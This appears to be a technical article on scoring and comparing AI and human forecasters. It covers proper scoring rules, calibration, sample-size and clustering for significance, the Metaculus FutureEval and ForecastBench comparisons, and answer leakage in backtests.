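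CRPS is strictly proper as long as the forecasts have finite averages, and it gives credit for near misses. The log score of a numerical forecast depends only on the probability density at the exact outcome, so it treats density placed one unit away the same as density placed a thousand units away. A practical drawback of CRPS is that it is measured in the units of the question. An error in dollars of national debt would swamp an error in percentage points of inflation, so a test that mixes such questions has to rescale the scores first.

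A score at one threshold can lead to the opposite conclusion from CRPS. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had language models forecast series that grow quickly and may then reverse, including weekly measles counts in US states from 1928 to 1962. Models with higher general capability had better CRPS results two weeks ahead (rank correlation 0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The Brier score at a single threshold showed no such decline.

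The disagreement was sharper on questions about a computer strategy game. For quantities that often shrink, such as a civilization's treasury, more capable models did better on a single-threshold Brier score (a correlation of 0.50) and worse on CRPS at the longest horizon (−0.50), although Merrill and colleagues computed both from the same forecasts. The stronger models extended the growth trend and raised their high-end estimates. If growth then reversed, those estimates were far too high, but a Brier score with its threshold elsewhere didn't penalize the error. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which presents the benchmark built on the game, also shows some models ranking well on Brier and lower on rescaled CRPS. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so current systems may behave differently, but a single threshold can miss such errors whichever models are tested.

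### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score mixes several things together, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote about Finley, found a way to separate them. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability $q_k$ on $n_k$ out of $N$ questions, that a share $o_k$ of those questions resolve yes, and that a share $\bar o$ of all the questions do. The average Brier score is then

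$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. (Meteorologists usually call it "resolution", which has another meaning in forecasting tournaments.) Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. The following table is a worked example with an invented set of 100 questions.

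| Forecast | Questions | Resolved yes | Share yes | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00125 | 0.020 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.00200 | 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.00325 | 0.070 |

The uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.00325 − 0.070 + 0.21, or about 0.143.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms by replacing each forecast with the share of yeses that followed it. Here, 0.05 becomes 0.10 and 0.90 becomes 0.80. The score improves to 0.14, and the size of the improvement is the miscalibration term. A forecaster who always said 0.3, the base rate, would score 0.21, which is 0.07 worse than 0.14, and that difference is the discrimination term. Almost all of the original forecaster's advantage over the base rate comes from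 telling the questions apart. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) extends the same idea to CRPS.

AI researchers more often report the *expected calibration error*, which averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones. In the table it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.045.

Both measures depend on having several forecasts at each probability. If a system never gives the same probability twice, every $o_k$ is 0 or 1, and the entire Brier score counts as miscalibration, even for an excellent forecaster. Evaluators usually avoid this by sorting forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, but moving the bin edges can change the result a good deal. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, prefer a method that merges neighboring forecasts until the share of yeses never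 falls as the forecast rises. With this method, the evaluator doesn't have to choose bin edges.

Even with perfect bins, a forecaster who knows almost nothing can be well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope, with a separate forecast for each cardinal. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in 100 succeeds. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five front-runners (20%) wins, and none of the others does. The informed forecaster therefore has a calibration error of about 0.01, compared with zero for the forecaster who knew only the number of cardinals.

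Part of the trouble is that there is only one conclave. The informed forecaster might be perfectly calibrated over many of them, if a front-runner wins about half the time. But in any single conclave the share of winning front-runners is either 20% or zero, so it can't match a forecast of 10%. The uninformed forecaster is certain to look perfect. The proper scores get this case right, because they also count discrimination:

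| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| 10% for five front-runners | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

In real tests, the better-calibrated forecaster can also be the less accurate one. Yang and colleagues compared language models with prices on Kalshi over 1,367 events. The small model Llama-4-Scout was slightly better calibrated than the market, with an expected calibration error of 0.060 against 0.069, but its Brier score was much worse, at 0.219 against 0.187.

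Calibration still matters. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an overconfident forecaster can get a good Brier score, but someone who weighs a probability against costs needs the probability to be right. In the invented table, events given a 0.90 chance happened only 80% of the time. A reader who acts only on probabilities above 0.85 would have acted on all 20 of those questions, when the 80% rate justified acting on none.

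### Mixing common and rare events

An average score also depends on which questions it includes. A forecaster who always reports the correct base rate $b$ has an expected Brier score of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for even-odds questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Because a perfect score is 0, better forecasts of the rare events can improve the score only slightly.

Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 with even odds. One forecaster has perfect foresight about the rare events but knows only the base rate for the even-odds questions. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the average Brier score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The log scores below assume that the second forecaster makes well-calibrated forecasts of about 0.18 and 0.82 on those questions.

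| Forecaster | Average Brier | Average log |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.149 | −0.446 |
| Perfect on the rare events | 0.125 | −0.347 |
| Modest skill on the even-odds questions | 0.099 | −0.338 |

The Brier score rewards modest skill at predicting near coin flips much more than perfect foresight about rare events. The log score also rewards the former more, but only slightly.

Whether this ranking is wrong depends on the questions. It would be absurd, for example, if the rare events were earthquakes and the even-odds questions were football matches. One remedy is to report the two groups separately. Another is to divide each group's score by the score expected from forecasting the base rate. With that adjustment, perfect foresight removes 100% of the avoidable error on half the questions and modest skill removes 40% on the other half, which reverses the ranking.

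If a score is divided by another number, that number has to be fixed in advance. Weather forecasters often use a *skill score*, which measures a forecaster's average score relative to the score that a reference forecast achieved on the same outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a test has a single question and that the forecaster and the reference forecast both put the probability at 5%. The forecaster gets the best expected skill score by reporting about 0.015%, because the reference scores so badly if the event happens and so well if it doesn't. The incentive to misreport fades as the number of independent questions grows, so it matters most in small tests.

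Comparing systems that answered different questions raises the same problem. Timing alone can make one set of questions easier, since an event that is uncertain a week before it resolves may be nearly certain a few hours before. Yang and colleagues therefore report the market's score next to the models' scores. ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, which doesn't change the forecaster's incentives if the estimate doesn't depend on their answer.

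According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench switched its official measure in March 2026 to an adjusted *Brier index*. The basic index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Answering 0.5 every time gives 50, and the forecaster in the calibration table would get 62. The index ranks systems on the same questions exactly as the average Brier score does. On a single question, though, it falls in proportion to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is the improper rule from the start of this section. This hardly matters over hundreds of questions, but it makes the index unsuitable for rewarding forecasts one at a time.

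### What propriety doesn't promise

A strictly proper rule removes one reason for dishonesty, but it doesn't make the forecaster well informed. Someone who knows only that 30% of questions resolve yes should answer 0.3 every time, and under a proper rule that answer gives them the best expected score.

A proper scoring rule doesn't ensure that the questions are worth asking. Sports accounted for 76% of the events in the Kalshi comparison, so its average scores mostly measure skill at forecasting sports. An evaluator who cares more about epidemics can give those questions more weight, and the score stays proper as long as the weights don't depend on the forecasts or the outcomes.

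The score also doesn't depend on how the forecaster arrived at the number. A system that reached 0.7 on the measles question by studying the outbreak in South Carolina would get the same 0.09 as one that reached 0.7 by confusing measles with mumps. Over many questions the second system should score worse, unless its errors happen to cancel out on the kind of question in the test.

The guarantee also applies only to the *expected* score, not to the chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said they had structured their answers to maximize their probability of winning. If only first place counts, a bold guess about an election that affects many questions can work better than an honest 50%.

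The proofs also assume that the resolver records outcomes correctly and that the forecast doesn't affect the outcomes. John McCarthy stated the second assumption in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that the usual scoring rules generally fail without it.

### Choosing a rule to fit a decision

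The Brier and log scores also don't directly account for how much a mistake harms the person using the forecast. Suppose a concert organizer can pay $2,000 to move a show indoors, or leave it outside and lose $10,000 if a thunderstorm hits. A needless move wastes $2,000, while failing to move before a storm costs $8,000 more than moving would have. Moving is worthwhile if the chance of a storm is above 2,000/10,000, or 0.2. Raising the forecast from 0.15 to 0.25 would therefore change the organizer's decision, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 would not.

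Loveday and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology use a score for a user who acts when the forecast is above a threshold $\theta$. The penalty is $2\theta$ for a false alarm, $2(1-\theta)$ for a miss, and zero otherwise. With $\theta = 0.2$, the penalties are 0.4 and 1.6, the same one-to-four ratio as the organizer's losses.

Averaging this penalty over all thresholds, with equal weight on each, gives the Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of $q$ causes a false alarm for every user with a threshold below $q$, and

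$$\int_0^q 2\theta\,d\theta = q^2.$$

If the event does happen, the same calculation over the thresholds above $q$ gives $(1-q)^2$. Weighting the thresholds by $1/(2\theta(1-\theta))$, which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the log score with its sign reversed. Accuracy puts all the weight on the threshold 0.5. Under mild conditions, every proper rule is a weighted average over thresholds, so choosing a rule means deciding which users matter. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) similarly proves, for decisions in general, that a rule is proper if and only if it equals the loss of some decision-maker who acts on the forecast.

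Two scoring rules can disagree about which forecaster is better. If 19 of 20 questions resolve yes, a system that answers 0.99 every time gets a better Brier score than one that always answers 0.90 (0.0491 against 0.0500), but a worse log score (−0.240 against −0.215).

The two systems lead to different actions only for users whose thresholds lie between 0.90 and 0.99. These users would act 20 times and be wrong once if they followed the bold system, and would never act if they followed the cautious one. Because the event happens 95% of the time, acting is the better policy only for thresholds below 0.95, so the bold system is better from 0.90 to 0.95 and the cautious system from 0.95 to 0.99. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which slightly favors the bold system because its range is wider, while the log score gives extra weight to the thresholds nearest 1.

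Loveday and colleagues found a real case in the Bureau's thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia. Meteorologists there adjust an automated forecast before publishing it. The adjusted forecast for the next day was worse than the automated one for users who act at a threshold between 22% and 29%, and at least as good for everyone else. The meteorologists had often capped the forecast chance of a storm just below 30% to keep it consistent with a separate outlook in which storms were only "possible".

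An evaluator who knows the decision can put most of the weight on thresholds near the one that matters. Putting all of it on a single threshold is risky because the score is then no longer strictly proper. The organizer's forecaster would have no reason to distinguish 0.21 from 0.99, and the forecasts would be of little use to anyone with different costs, including the same organizer at a larger show.

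Theory gives little help in choosing a scoring rule for a general-purpose AI system, whose users are mostly unknown. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another, and *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) still describes the literature on the choice as very sparse. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. A plot of the average penalty at each threshold would also be useful. If one system's curve is lower everywhere, that system will rank first under every strictly proper rule. If the curves cross, readers can look up the thresholds they care about. The evaluator should choose which score will lead the report before seeing the results.

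The choice of scoring rule may also matter when developers train a model on it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open-weight model with five strictly proper rules and tested them on 965 questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, and the copy trained on the log score had the best log score, with a Brier score of 0.1653. Gaps that small can change with the random seed. A rule that concentrated its weight near 0.5 did worse, with a Brier score of 0.1731 and about twice the calibration error of the log-trained copy. That result comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence against the rule. Even this copy beat the untrained model, which scored 0.1861. In this experiment, training on outcomes made more difference than the choice among the five rules.

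## Telling skill from luck in a set of resolved questions

In the training experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the copies trained on the Brier score and the log score differed by 0.0005 in Brier score over 965 questions. On a test of that size, even a gap ten times larger could easily be luck.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The usual way to compare two systems is to give them the same questions and take the difference between their Brier scores on each one. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of those differences and $\delta$ the true average gap. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

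$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

independent questions. A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 makes that happen 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and a true gap of 0.01, the answer is 784 questions.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives the standard deviation. If two forecasters report $b$ and $p$ for an event with a true chance of $q$, the variance of the difference in their Brier scores is $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$. For an event with even odds, the standard deviation is therefore the distance between the two forecasts. The table applies this to a forecaster who correctly says 50% every time and a rival who is always wrong by the same amount.

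| Rival's error | Average Brier gap | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 784 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 0.20 | 196 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 0.30 | 87 |

So it takes nearly 800 questions to show that someone who is ten percentage points off on every question is the worse forecaster. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to compare AI agents' forecasts with Polymarket prices, and they assume the two typically differ by 15 points. Even with a more lenient one-sided test, they need about 350 questions to detect an advantage of 0.02 over the market and about 1,400 to detect 0.01. An agent that copies the market price always gets the same score as the market, so no number of questions will show whether it can forecast.

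When a test has too few questions, its significant results also exaggerate the true gap. With 100 questions and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.01. A true gap of 0.01 has only a 17% chance of producing a significant result in the right direction. When it does, the measured gap will be at least 1.96 times the true one, and about 2.5 times on average.

An evaluator needs far fewer questions to compare two systems if both answer the same ones. In the example from the first section, where the true chance is 0.7 and the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.6, the evaluator needs about 660 shared questions. If each system answered its own separate set, the evaluator would need about 3,300 for each, because the luck of the outcomes would no longer cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for both designs and recommends reporting the paired differences with their standard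 errors.

The spread of the differences varies widely. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts, using 202 Metaculus questions. When different models shared the same information, deliberation improved the average log score by 0.020, with a standard deviation of 0.117 and a p-value of 0.017. With copies of a single model, the score worsened by the same amount, but the standard deviation was 0.194 and the p-value 0.144. The smallest effect that 202 questions could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the setup.

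### Questions that share a cause

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same months seldom are. Paleka and colleagues describe a system forecasting 2025 from September 2024. The answers to many questions about US policy, such as whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments, depended partly on who won the presidential election. A forecaster who leaned toward the winner would have scored better on all of those questions.

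If the questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the evaluator needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many questions. For groups of 20 with a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the number needed from 784 to about 1,530.

Writing more questions about the same event soon adds little information. If questions that all depend on one election have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, a thousand of them carry about as much information as 20 independent questions, and no number of them can carry more than that.

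The standard remedy is a *clustered* standard error. If $d_i$ is the score difference on question $i$ and $\bar d$ is the average over all $n$ questions, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar d)\Bigr)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the differences within a group before squaring them, so twenty lucky answers with one cause count as one large piece of luck. Evaluators of language models often skip this step. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the reported error is half the true one, a result with a p-value of 0.05 should really have one of about 0.33.

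Clustering has limits. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. Someone also has to decide which questions belong together, and some causes affect nearly all of them. Paleka and colleagues mention COVID-19, which would have put almost every question about 2020 in the same group.

### Why the winner is often a gambler

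Causes shared across questions also affect who wins. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every question in the contest has a 2/3 chance of resolving yes, and if tails, 1/3. An honest forecaster who can't see the coin says 1/2 every time. One gambler always says 2/3, and another always says 1/3.

| Forecaster | Log score per question, if heads | If tails | Average |
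|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second whichever way the coin lands. Because of chance variation, the honest forecaster would win a 100-question contest only about 4% of the time. One of the gamblers would win the other 96%, even though each is a worse forecaster.

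Some human contestants have worked this out. According to Paleka and colleagues, the contest winner quoted in the previous section also divided the chance of being right by the number of competitors making similar predictions. An AI system can benefit without planning to. If developers enter many systems with different biases, the one whose bias happened to match the year's events will tend to come first, and its score will overstate its skill.

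Running the contest over separate periods helps, as long as each period has its own hidden coin. In the example, each gambler beats the honest forecaster about 48% of the time in one period but only about 18% over three. Paleka and colleagues point out that the forecast dates have to move as well as the resolution dates, because otherwise the same election can decide the results in every period. With hundreds of entrants, some will probably guess right in all three periods, so it is safer to pick the winner on one set of questions and measure its skill on another.

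Trading profits are even harder to interpret. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. At fair prices, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. But a great many people trade on these markets, and winners are more likely than losers to talk about their results, so the founder's profit is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if no one else had tried.

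Profit is a poor measure of forecasting skill because it also depends on the timing and size of the bets, and it can vary widely between platforms. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days. The models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament series, avoids several of these problems. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 tournament, the live test from the first section. The ten professional forecasters (Pros) had three days for each question and could discuss it together, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

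Metaculus chose the ten bots on the team by their results on questions that the Pros didn't answer, so luck that helped a bot get onto the team couldn't raise the team's score on the 99 shared questions. Metaculus also gave less weight to some of the bot-only questions because their outcomes were likely to be correlated.

The bots' own ranking uses *peer scores*, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question, so that a hard question doesn't count against those who attempt it. The top ten bots' average peer scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. The scores of ten equally skilled bots with independent luck would typically spread over 6 or 7 points, so the order of the top ten is very weak evidence of which bots are more skilled.

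For the two teams, Metaculus uses a *head-to-head score*. On a question that resolves yes, it is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}},$$

which is 100 times the difference between their log scores. A negative average means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
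| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Summer interval is an estimate from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. When the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a score of −20 roughly means that the bots gave it 49%, and a score of −1.25 means a little over 59%.

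The bots' improvement between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The change from Spring to Summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784). The intervals are also narrower in 2026 than in 2025, even though the number of questions hardly changed. We'd expect this if the bots' forecasts had moved closer to the Pros', but a different mix of questions could have the same effect.

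Neither 2026 result shows that the teams are equally good. Judging by the width of the Spring interval, 99 questions could reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points or more. If the true gap is 1.25 points, detecting it would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 tournaments of this size. At three tournaments a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed completely long before then.

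In Spring the Pros also had the better score on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin flip. The result was still a near-tie because many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros'. Win counts, like accuracy, are a poor measure of skill because a forecaster can win most questions by being slightly too confident and then lose heavily on the rest.

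The individual results still favored people. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in Spring, and four of the ten did in Summer. The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 Summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

Bots have done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, 2026, a bot was leading the Summer Cup and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Ranks in an open contest need some care to interpret, however, because entrants can skip questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the Spring Cup, which is in the top 3%, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

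### The dispute over parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench has far more questions than FutureEval but much older human forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices and half from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

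The systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the comparison depends on adjusting for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains the adjustment for the platform questions. The leaderboard measures difficulty as the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's Brier score. Someone who submitted exactly that price would get an adjusted score of zero, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

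The human score comes from forecasts that 39 superforecasters made on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their platform questions had resolved. On these, their median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 (−0.0403 to −0.0055).

Cassi was therefore ahead by 0.0047. The two sets of questions don't overlap, so we can treat the errors as roughly independent. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.029 in Cassi's. Superforecasters beat the general public by 0.025 on ForecastBench in 2024. The institute's phrase "statistically indistinguishable" is accurate, but the results on these questions are also consistent with superforecasters leading Cassi by almost as much as they led the public.

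Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline comes only from 2024 forecasts. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.) The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from those forecasts grows less reliable over time. The extrapolation assumes that beating the market by 0.02 is as hard now as it was in 2024. If AI traders have since made prices more accurate, the market is harder to beat, and the method would underrate the new systems. If prices have become less accurate, the method would overrate those systems.

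Dominus also checked whether an unusual mix of questions could explain the superforecasters' score. The mix matters because forecasters generally find it easier to beat the market when the market is uncertain. But reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full set changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The published Brier index is much less stable, because the leaderboard adds the current average difficulty of all the platform questions to the adjusted score before converting it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on these questions. By August the index for the same superforecaster forecasts had fallen to 75.6 because the average question had become harder. Index values are therefore comparable between forecasters only on the same date.

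Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. This is a fair point about what the benchmark measures. The median of 39 people captures some of the benefit of a team, but not that of discussion. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. The Metaculus Pros did discuss their questions, and their lead over the bots has also become too small to detect.

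### Many entries and a visible price

ForecastBench accepts many entries, sometimes several from one developer, and the best of so many will look good partly through luck. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price they had been shown. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly better than the price.

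Dominus defends the uncorrected values on the grounds that other people had singled out these two before the analysis. That defense works for the superforecasters, who took part in 2024 as the human benchmark. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the July announcement singled out its system for ranking high on mostly the same data. A fairer test would use only questions that resolved after the announcement.

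A system could also score well by repeating the market price. ForecastBench's standard setup includes a price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculates that repeating the price would earn an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored about 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score for submitting the price unchanged.

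Copying the market price can't fully explain the top results, though. Cassi's index was 76.6, and even the fresher price from the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters also saw the older price, and some mentioned it in their rationales. Unless Cassi's lead over the market is luck, its system adds information beyond the price, as the superforecasters do. This doesn't show how it would perform on questions without a market, which matters more to anyone who wants forecasts they can't already look up.

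Paleka and colleagues propose giving a system the human crowd's forecasts and measuring its advantage over the crowd. The system then gains nothing by copying the crowd, but the test is harder to pass and the differences are smaller, so telling skill from luck takes more questions.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onward, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied on market-based trackers. The Fed makes about eight decisions a year, so the test had little more than a dozen questions, all about the same economy. Good Judgment's main example of superforecasters beating the market is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. Their Brier score on that question was less than 0.01 better than the market's.

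All of these tests also favor short horizons. The Spring FutureEval questions resolved within about five months, and a system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts. Good Judgment would prefer questions from decision-makers, with a range of horizons and regular updates. A test of two-year forecasts would be more relevant to many plans, but it would take two years to run. The outcomes would also share more causes, since a single war or recession could affect all of them.

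The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. New human forecasts on the same questions as the AI systems would remove the need to extrapolate from 2024. The round would still need about 784 independent questions to settle whether the two groups differ by 0.01, and the superforecasters' last round has so far produced 57 resolved questions from forecasting platforms.

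## Testing on past events without letting the answer leak in

At 99 shared questions per tournament, a live test can take years to show which of two close competitors is better. A backtest avoids the wait by using questions that have already resolved. The tester

1. chooses a past date and questions that were open on that date,
2. restricts the evidence to what was public by then,
3. confirms that the model's training data ends before the outcomes became public,
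4. asks for the forecasts, and
5. scores them.

The answer can leak in at any step of a test. Suppose a tester in December 2026 reuses the measles question from the first section, with October 27, 2025 as the forecast date. A careless search could return the CDC's final count for 2025, and that count may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

### Choosing the questions

Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer, as with the earlier question about a civil war in Sudan. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. It can also happen when the answer is no. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a tester reuses that question in 2025, a system that knows the year can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and only her death could have settled the question sooner.

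The rates given earlier for such questions, at least 3.8% and at least 10%, come from datasets by Halawi and colleagues (2024) and Tao and colleagues (2025).

Questions written from later news articles can give away their answers, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Dai and colleagues (2025) generated the Daily Oracle dataset this way. One of its questions asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call that judgment subjective.

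They also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer such questions without any documents. It reached about 80% accuracy on Daily Oracle, whose questions the paper describes as yes-or-no in one place and four-option in another. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the model reached only 55% and 59%. They say an earlier dataset by Paleka and others, also written from news, has similar shortcuts, but give no rate for it.

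Choosing questions without looking at the outcomes is safer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduces FABench, which takes its events mainly from calendars, news and markets that predate its forecast date of July 1, 2026. One question asks whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures, so nobody can pick one that makes the question interesting in hindsight. However, according to the paper, the writers of some questions could see the outcomes.

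*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses a riskier method. It strictly limits systems to Reddit posts from before the forecast date, but keeps a question only if those posts strongly support the outcome that occurred. Access to the posts improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models on the 216 remaining questions. The benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, which would include some where Reddit users were confidently wrong.

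### Freezing the evidence

Many backtests tell a search engine to return only pages dated before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. A language model graded about 73,000 pages for leaks, and its grades agreed fairly well with human grades on a sample of 134.

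| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some pages had changed since their listed date. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a tracking page from 2017 that now covered launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by omitting an event. A CNN timeline of US–Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which strongly suggests that none had started by 2024.

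El Lahib and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with clean documents and 0.108 with the documents that leaked most. Leakage would have a smaller effect in an ordinary backtest, because many questions have no such page.

A second language model can read the search results and remove those with later information. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with four models and 300 questions, on a 100-point scale where higher is better.

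| Evidence | Scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| None | 41–45 |
| Date filter and content filter | 56–61 |
| Date filter only | 72–73 |

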